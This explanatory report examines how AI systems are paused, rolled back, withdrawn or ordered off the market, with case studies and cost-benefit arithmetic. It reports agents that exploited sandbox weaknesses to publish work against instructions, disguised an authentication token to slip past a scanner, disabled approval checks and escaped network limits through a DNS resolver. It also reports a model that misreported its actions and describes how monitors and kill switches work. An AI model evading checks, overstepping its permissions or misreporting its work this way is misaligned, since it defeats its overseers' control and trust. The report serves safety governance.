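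Accidents follow a different procedure. Airlines must report them to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the cause but doesn't assign blame. US law bars lawyers from using the board's report, including its conclusions about the cause, as evidence in a claim for damages. Families can still sue, and their lawyers can use factual records that the board's investigators collected.

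The FAA also has a programme for airlines, which is a closer model for AI companies because it deals with organisations instead of individuals. An airline can avoid a fine for an unintentional violation if it stops the violation immediately, tells the FAA promptly and makes a lasting fix. It normally has to report the violation before the FAA learns of it some other way. The programme doesn't protect the airline from private lawsuits.

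Under similar rules, OpenAI would probably have got no protection for the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face had announced it five days before OpenAI admitted its role. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified either, because of the 29-day wait. Anthropic's nine days would fall just within the ten-day limit for pilots, but only if the count started when it found the tip. If a regulator decided that Anthropic should have noticed in July, it would have been far too late. The "should have noticed" test is worth copying because it stops a developer from gaining extra time by monitoring its agents badly.

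An AI safe harbour could protect near-miss reports and engineers' analysis of causes but leave the underlying logs available to courts, so that a victim could still prove what an agent did. This would work only if developers had to keep the logs, so GovAI's recommendation on preserving data matters for compensation as well as safety.

### Employees as a source of warnings

People at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least 29 days before the Australian government did. An earlier warning could probably have come only from an employee.

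California's SB 53 would probably not have protected that employee. It bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but only for certain disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A breach of a statistics website falls far short of a catastrophic risk. The disclosure must also go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures.

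Other laws are broader. California's general whistleblower law protects workers who tell a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal, which could include unauthorised access to a computer system. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and in limited circumstances they also protect people who go public. An employee would still have to work out which law applied before speaking, often without being able to show the evidence to a lawyer.

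On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

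The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern, and whether dismissal was justified would depend on what the information was and what the researcher had permission to share. SB 53 might not settle the matter either, because an outside evaluator such as METR isn't among the recipients it lists. Colleagues who see a problem in an agent's logs have to decide whether to speak up, with much less information than OpenAI's investigators had, and some may decide it is safer to say nothing.

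## How does an organisation delay, pause or withdraw a system?

Someone who can act on a warning usually has more options than leaving the system alone or shutting it down. A developer or deployer can hold back a release, limit who uses the system, disable one function, return to an earlier version, stop jobs that are running or retire the model.

### Six steps, from mildest to most severe

| Step | What it stops | How fast it works | Whom it hurts |
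|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a release | Outside use of the new version | At once | People waiting for the improvements, and the developer's sales |
| Limit users | Use by certain people, or heavy use by anyone | Minutes to hours | People who lose access, including some wrongly suspected of misuse |
| Disable a function | One kind of output or action | Minutes to hours, if the function has its own switch | People who rely on that function |
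| Roll back a version | Faults that arrived with the latest update | Under an hour for some software, about a day for a large model | People who had come to rely on the update |
| Halt running jobs | Everything those jobs are doing | Seconds to hours | Anyone waiting for the work, or left with half of it |
| Retire the model | All further use on the developer's servers | Usually after months of notice | Everyone who built on the model or prefers it |

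The order isn't fixed. Halting one research job hurts fewer people than disabling a function that millions use every day.

Withholding a release causes little disruption because nobody outside the company depends on the new version yet. But employees can still use the model, and the four agent incidents described earlier all happened in training, testing or internal use.

An organisation can limit how much people use a system as well as who can use it. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became hostile to some users in long conversations and told others it loved them. Microsoft capped conversations at five questions, so the chatbot stayed available to everyone but conversations rarely got long enough for it to misbehave. Companies also limit access for commercial reasons, sometimes protecting existing customers at the expense of new ones. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers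 to its $200-a-month plan in September 2026 because it was short of computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Google blocked its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people in February 2024, after it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as people of several races. Google left the rest of the product running and began restoring the function about six months later, starting with paying users. A company can disable one function quickly only if its engineers have built it to switch off separately.

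A rollback helps only if the fault came with the latest version and the company has kept the previous one. Rolling back ordinary software can be quick. In July 2025, a faulty code change disrupted OpenAI's servers. Engineers reversed it, and the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for one model and 35 minutes for ChatGPT's search function, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Restoring the earlier GPT-4o took about a day, because OpenAI had to replace a heavily used model without interrupting the service.

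Halting an agent halfway through a task can leave things worse than letting it finish. If the benefits office stops an agent that is moving claimants' records to a new database, some records may be in the old database, some in the new one and a few in both. Somebody then has to work out from the logs what the agent did and either complete the move or reverse it.

Retiring a model affects people who had no problem with it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI didn't remove GPT-4o for safety reasons, but a withdrawal on those grounds would upset the same people.

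### Planning a halt in advance

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early account of these options, adapts the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. "Deployment corrections" are changes a developer can make after releasing a model and finding it dangerous. They include restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, banning certain uses and shutting the model down. The framework has four stages: preparing, monitoring and analysing, carrying out the correction, and recovering.

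O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain a team that handles corrections, and agree with business customers in advance that access may change. Without such an agreement, a developer that cuts off access to a dangerous model could breach its contracts. The paper proposes this framework but doesn't test whether it reduces harm. The paper also excludes models with downloadable weights, because a developer can't enforce most of these steps on private copies.

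Developers have since put parts of this into practice, starting with triggers. A trigger is a condition that requires staff to act once it is met. Setting it early saves them from arguing, a week before a launch, about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model reached that threshold if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

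In August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, then an unreleased model, and could not rule out that it had critical cyber capabilities, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. If the framework had required proof that Astra was dangerous, development could have continued at full speed while evaluators looked for it.

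Someone also needs the authority to act on a trigger at any hour. A plan should name that person and a deputy, and let them stop the system without approval from whoever is responsible for the launch. OpenAI instead pages its safety, security and research teams together. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule leaves open who decides if the teams disagree.

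People who depend on a system need a large enough fallback when it is halted. Suppose the benefits system handles 4,000 claims a day, and ten caseworkers can check 1,000 by hand. If the office halts the system with only those ten people available, the backlog grows by 3,000 claims a day and reaches 30,000 after ten working days. It might work better to let the system keep flagging claims but stop the flags from blocking payments. If the system flags 5% of claims, two caseworkers could check all 200 each day, and people like Marta would still get their rent money.

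Drills matter because a rollback can go wrong. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, where old code began sending unwanted orders to the stock market. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A rehearsal on a copy of the system might have shown staff that the earlier version was causing the unwanted orders.

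Finally, a plan should set the conditions for restarting the system in advance, because managers who write them during a pause will be under pressure to make them easy. The benefits office could require the repaired matching component to process 3,000 past claims with double-filed wages and flag none of them falsely. If it passed, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its false-flag rate for such claims at about 0.1%.

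### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

In spring 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It had also passed the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment, but staff soon saw behaviour the tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened.

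Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. The new model kept trying. In one internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that significantly improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to submit the work publicly.

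OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. At least six later record-setting entries cited it. Another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, built on it while an outside company was testing that model on the same contest. Pausing the model behind the leak couldn't undo the disclosure. The leak did little harm because the secret was a way to train a small model faster, but the same sequence of events could have exposed a password or a patient's file.

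In another case, while trying to solve a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted solutions it couldn't see. It tried to get them from the grading server, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner didn't detect it. The model said openly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

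After several such incidents OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- Staff turned the observed failures into new tests, meant to resemble real use in length and content.
- OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because it had been forgetting them during long tasks.
- A new monitor reviewed the whole sequence of actions and could pause a session and alert the user.
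- Users got a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

OpenAI checked the repairs by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second coding agent with its approval checks turned off, although it didn't need to. In another, it looked for a missing resource by connecting to other machines, and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it tried to end every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out.

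OpenAI then restored access for a limited group. Several weeks later it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The first version had interrupted users too often, so staff were still adjusting it.

This is one of the most complete public accounts of an AI developer detecting a fault in use, halting the system, changing its tests and restarting. The process worked largely because few people had access and OpenAI was watching what the model did. There is less evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI didn't report how many actions the safeguards caught, and a model may not attempt the same action again when a situation is replayed. The monitor also lets the user decide whether to continue after an alert, and someone who has waited two days for a result has a reason to call the alert false.

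OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day it recognised its role in the Hugging Face breach. At that time, its monitoring focused on internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

### The training pauses of August and September

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided job by job which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while engineers strengthened the research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses.

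OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended. It was the company's first pause in development over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. Many other jobs also stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety research first, which makes sense because stopping that research delays the work needed to end a pause.

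The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access was working on an information-search task when it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI considered this less serious than its earlier incidents.

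TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI said it would resume after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked the system again to look for others. It also told reporters that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed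 US government sites* (2026). This second condition is much looser, because an outsider could check whether OpenAI had carried out a test but not whether it felt confident.

OpenAI said it would not resume the run that had produced the escaping agent, even though its training already penalised escapes. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model to its task. It also expected to need more pauses as its models improved.

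### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described a system that could stop research jobs much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents it as a central record of every job in which a model is running for research, whether for training, evaluation or data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how a halt works:

1. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions and detects a possible danger.
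2. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or sends the job's identification number to Control Room with an order to stop.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the server checks whether the job still has permission to run.
4. The server refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more.

A halt can take up to 35 seconds because servers store a temporary copy of each job's permission instead of checking with Control Room on every request. Until that copy expires, a server may keep accepting requests from a job that someone has already stopped. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

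If a 35-second halt had followed the alert on 20 September, the agent would have stopped about 19 minutes after the incident began instead of after nearly three hours. Most of those 19 minutes would have been spent detecting the problem, so an instant halt would have saved little more time. Stopping a model's output doesn't undo the actions it has already taken, and a program that an agent has started on someone else's server may keep running.

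Control Room "fails closed", which means that if it breaks down, or somebody disables or tampers with it, servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. An agent therefore can't escape control by attacking the off switch. However, a technical fault in this one system can also stop all of OpenAI's most advanced research. A laboratory can tolerate such an interruption, but a hospital that depends on software to read scans probably couldn't, unless doctors were ready to take over. OpenAI uses separate procedures to withdraw models from its public services.

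### Releases that developers held back

On 28 September 2026, during the second training pause, news broke that OpenAI was cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

OpenAI held off on releasing a new model after internal tests showed that it had become less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It had also become more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that it would concentrate on making later models safer.

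These faults reinforce each other, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the agent hasn't reported. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car with unreliable brakes. But he noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

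OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. According to testimony, the committee has formally requested a delay twice. That is some evidence that its members use their authority, but to judge how strict they are, outsiders would also need to know how many releases the committee has reviewed and whether the company waited each time.

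Anthropic has relied more on staged release. In April 2026 it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, including large software companies, so they could find and fix flaws in their own products before similar models became widely available. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first. Anthropic said then that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. 北京商报 reported that by late September the company had frozen the settings of some reinforcement learning environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

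### When is a pause worth its cost?

Suppose a company suspects a fault in a system that people are using. Let *p* be the probability that the concern is real, *h* the harm the system does each day if it is, and *b* the benefit people lose each day if the company pauses it. Continuing causes an expected harm of *p* × *h* a day, so a pause is worthwhile as long as

*p* × *h* > *b*, or *p* > *b*/*h*

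If *b* is $2 million and *h* is $50 million, the threshold is 2/50, or 4%. The company should pause even if the concern is 95% likely to be a false alarm, because the remaining 5% chance that it is real is above the threshold.

For a company that bears only a tenth of the harm, *h* is 5, so its threshold is 2/5, or 40%. If the concern has a 10% chance of being real, the expected harm to everyone is $5 million a day, well above the benefit of $2 million. The company's share of that harm is only $0.5 million, so pausing loses it money on average, and its managers may keep the system running even if they are honest about the risk.

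| Situation | *h* | *b* | Pause if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's harm counts | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| The company bears a tenth of the harm | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Fines and compensation make the company bear half | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Everyone's harm counts, and a fallback preserves three-quarters of the benefit | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |

The 40% threshold is based on the company losing the whole $2 million a day, but some of that benefit goes to its users. If the company's own loss is $0.5 million a day, its threshold falls to 10%.

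A good fallback makes it sensible to act on weaker evidence, as the last row shows. For the same reason, it makes sense to try milder steps early, provided they stop the harm. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had the previous model and lost only the improvements, so even a modest chance of serious harm could justify the decision.

Nobody knows *p* and *h* precisely, but the calculation shows which errors matter. Even a small chance of very great harm can determine the decision, because it can greatly raise the average value of *h*. Suppose staff think *h* is equally likely to be 10 or 500. The average is 255, which gives a threshold of about 0.8%. If they used only the lower figure because it seemed more realistic, the threshold would be 20%.

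The calculation also helps to set conditions for restarting. Suppose the company pauses because *p* is 10%, then runs a test that would detect a real fault 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%

This is still just above the 4% threshold, so the system should stay paused. A second, independent clean test lowers *p* to about 1.7%, so the company can restart it. Repeating the first test on the same examples wouldn't count as independent, because it would probably miss the same faults.

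### Harm that nobody can undo

The daily calculation assumes that a pause ends the harm. Often it does not, for example when somebody has died or an agent has published private data. The problem is greatest for downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall them after release.

Suppose a developer is ready to publish a model's weights, people would use them for 1,000 days, and another 30 days of testing would establish whether a suspected fault is real. With the same values of *h* and *b*, waiting costs 30 × 2 = 60 if the concern is false. If it is real, the developer never publishes the weights and avoids a net harm of (50 − 2) × 1,000 = 48,000. Waiting is worthwhile when

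*p* × 48,000 > (1 − *p*) × 60

which is true for any *p* above about 0.12%. If the model stayed on the developer's own servers, the developer could release it at once, run the same tests and withdraw it after 30 days if necessary. Only 30 days of harm would then be at stake, and the threshold would be 4%. The inability to recall the weights makes it reasonable to wait on evidence more than 30 times weaker.

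The benefit of waiting depends on what the developer learns in the meantime. If the tests had only a 50% chance of finding a real fault, the threshold would roughly double, to 0.24%. If the developer ran no tests and published the weights after 30 days anyway, the delay would only postpone the harm, and the threshold would go back up to 4%.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. Sam Altman said the company couldn't take the weights back once it had released them, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

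### Can outsiders rely on voluntary pauses?

Unlike a chatbot going offline, a training pause is almost invisible from outside, and in September ChatGPT's users would have noticed no change. The public knew what OpenAI had stopped, and for how long, mainly because OpenAI announced it. Transluce had also found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions about it. If a company controls the evidence of both a problem and its fix, outsiders can't tell whether it paused out of caution or because pausing suited it.

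This argument supports inspection but is a weak reason not to pause. An outside assessor could check job records such as those in Control Room, or compare the electricity and computing power a company uses before and during a pause. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield went further, arguing that talk of slowing down had changed little and that governments should set enforceable limits.

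Competition is probably the strongest reason for a company to avoid a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, citing its rivals, Axios reported. President Trump made the same argument about countries in September, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

A pause can still be right for everyone else even if the company loses customers to a rival. If half its users move to a rival whose product has the same fault, the pause prevents only half the harm, but it also gives up only half the benefit, so the threshold stays at 4%. Losing users is a much stronger objection to pausing if the rival's product is worse. If half the users switch to one that does twice as much harm per user, the total harm doesn't fall. The same could be true of a national pause if less careful developers abroad took over the work.

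Companies could avoid this by pausing together. Altman discussed the idea with OpenAI's staff in September, though Siddiqui reported that agreement with competitors might be difficult. Competition law is one difficulty, since rivals that agree to hold back products may harm customers. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A rule that applied to every developer would avoid both problems.

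People who rely on a system can also legitimately object to losing it. A disabled person may use a chatbot to write letters, and a small clinic may have no one else to read its scans. Adding up these users' losses and weighing them against other people's injuries can hide the fact that a few users bear most of the loss. A fallback helps, as does advance warning when the danger allows it. A company could also keep a restricted version running for the people who would suffer most without it, but it has to know who they are before it shuts the system down.

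## When can outside authorities stop a system?

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. An outside authority can order a halt against the company's wishes if a law covers the problem and the authority has enough evidence, but the order only works if someone who controls access to the system obeys it.

### The powers and what they require

The EU's AI Act has separate procedures for systems and general-purpose models. In both, withdrawal means taking a product off the market, and recall means getting it back from people who already have it, or disabling it.

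When a national market surveillance authority has reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the EU AI Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority requires corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall (European Commission summary of Article 79). The operator has at most 15 working days to take that action (*AI Act Documents*). If the operator fails to act, the authority can ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system on its national market (myctrl.tools, *Article 79.5*). Authorities in other EU countries then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits (Springlex, *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure*). If any of them objects, the Commission reviews the order.

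An authority can also act when a high-risk system follows every rule but still presents a risk (Springlex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*). It can remove a system for persistent paperwork failures, such as a missing registration or safety mark (*Article 83*). But the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits don't apply until December 2027, so no authority can yet find the fraud system in Marta's case in breach of them.

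For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about the EU as a whole. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", according to the Commission's text of Article 93. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The article sets no deadline, and the AI Office may hold talks with the developer before making a request.

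| Power | What the authority or claimant has to show | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systems | A risk to health, safety or rights, and usually a breach of the Act | Up to 15 working days for the operator to act, after an evaluation |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit |
| EU data protection order | Unlawful use of personal data | On receipt |
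| California driverless permit | An unreasonable risk, or misleading safety information | Immediate |
| US vehicle recall | A defect that makes the vehicle unsafe | Days if the company agrees, years if it resists |
| US preliminary injunction | A likely win at trial, irreparable harm in the meantime, and a balance of hardship and public interest in favour of a halt | Days to months |

A vehicle recall usually repairs cars without taking them off the road. The US regulator NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings for drivers, but the cars stayed in use throughout the investigation and the recall.

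Courts can also stop a system permanently, though a full case is slow. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI, a government program that combined personal data to flag possible benefit fraud, violated the right to private life. The government then stopped using SyRI, almost two years after campaigners had sued.

If Marta's city is in the EU, data protection law may be the quickest route in her case. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A flag that stops her rent money before anyone opens her file is probably such a decision. The data protection authority could order the office to stop using flags this way, and it would not have to prove that the model or the matching component was faulty.

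### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land reports. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the leak, and also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users the next day.

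In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, give people a way to object to its use in training, and ask users their age. It made the changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. The conditions were specific enough that both sides could tell when OpenAI had met them.

The fine took much longer. In 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis and for a lack of transparency, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. The court also removed an order to run a media campaign about AI training, according to Wilson Sonsini's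 *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), written by OpenAI's own lawyers.

PPC Land explains that the ruling depended on whether Italy was entitled to decide the case; the court didn't find that OpenAI had obeyed the law. Under EU data law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads. OpenAI had no such base when the Garante issued its emergency order, but it had set one up in Ireland by the time of the fine. The annulment came almost three years after OpenAI had changed its product and didn't undo those changes.

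### Italy and DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days of its release. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China (Garante's *IA*). The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and issued an order on 30 January.

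The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive" limit on processing the data of people in Italy, which took effect as soon as the companies received it. It set no conditions for resuming and left any further decision until the end of an investigation.

The order's practical effect is hard to see. By that day DeepSeek had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy, but people there could still reach its website, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The Garante treated this continued access as proof that the companies did offer the service in Italy. OpenAI had negotiated because it wanted its Italian users back, but DeepSeek had less to negotiate about because it denied having any.

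### Cruise's driverless permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV says Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection. But nobody in the meeting mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and obtained the full footage on 13 October.

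On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The misrepresentation was important because a permit system depends on what the company tells the regulator. If the DMV had seen the full footage at the first meeting, it could have acted up to ten days sooner.

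Two months before it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the DMV had tried a milder step, asking the company to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. When it suspended the permits, it told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement but kept the final decision. Cruise could still test cars with a person at the wheel, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a crash. It never regained the driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the $1.5 million it paid to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and the $500,000 criminal fine it paid for a false one.

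### Grok and images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, each day of delay in stopping it allowed more than 250,000 further images.

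X first restricted image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The attorney general then sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing such images, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January.

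Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days, once X had added safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block after 22 days, accepting written commitments but reserving the right to block Grok again. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in late January, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they said the person hadn't consented. Nobody can say how much the two blocks contributed to X's changes, because many governments, advertisers and newspapers were applying pressure at the same time.

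| Case | What prompted the order | Time to the order | Condition for return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | A data leak and missing privacy safeguards | 10 days from the leak | A published list of changes | Back after about four weeks; court later annulled the fine |
| DeepSeek, Italy | An inadequate reply about personal data | 2 days from the first letter | None set | App gone from stores, website still reachable |
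| Cruise, California | A crash and missing information about it | 22 days from the crash | The DMV's satisfaction | Driverless permits never restored |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Sexualised images of real people | About two weeks from the surge | Safeguards and commitments from X | Back after 22 and 12 days, with some faults remaining |

### Why some orders worked better than others

In all four cases the authority used a law that already existed. The Garante didn't need a law about chatbots, because the rules on personal data already applied to them. But authorities couldn't act on what their laws didn't cover. Ofcom could investigate X under Britain's Online Safety Act, but said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because of how the Act treats chatbots.

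Control over access made the greatest difference to whether authorities could stop a system. Cruise couldn't legally run an empty car in California without a permit, and its cars were large, few and easy to spot. OpenAI could block Italian users from ChatGPT because it ran the model on its own servers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had no comparable control over access to DeepSeek.

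Authorities relied on evidence from incidents, and they issued orders fastest when that evidence was public. Anyone could read DeepSeek's privacy policy or see the pictures Grok posted on X. In the Cruise case, the company held the most important evidence, and the same would be true of most agent incidents. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI.

### What an order cannot reach

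Users can get around a national block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. During the Malaysian block, Grok's account on X posted that a VPN would get past it. In a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for avoiding the block rose. A block can still protect people who wouldn't bother to evade it, but it does little to stop someone determined to make sexual images of a colleague.

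Authorities have a harder time stopping a model once its weights have been downloaded. DeepSeek's model and code are freely available to use and modify, according to datenschutz-notizen. An Italian firm can run the model on its own computers, where the order against the chatbot service doesn't apply. A recall can't retrieve such copies, so an authority worried about what the model can do would have to act separately against websites that host it, companies that build products on it and people who misuse it.

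### An order with 90 minutes' notice

In June 2026, the US government issued the fastest known order against an advanced model. Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak that could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and expose its cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take down Fable and the related Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

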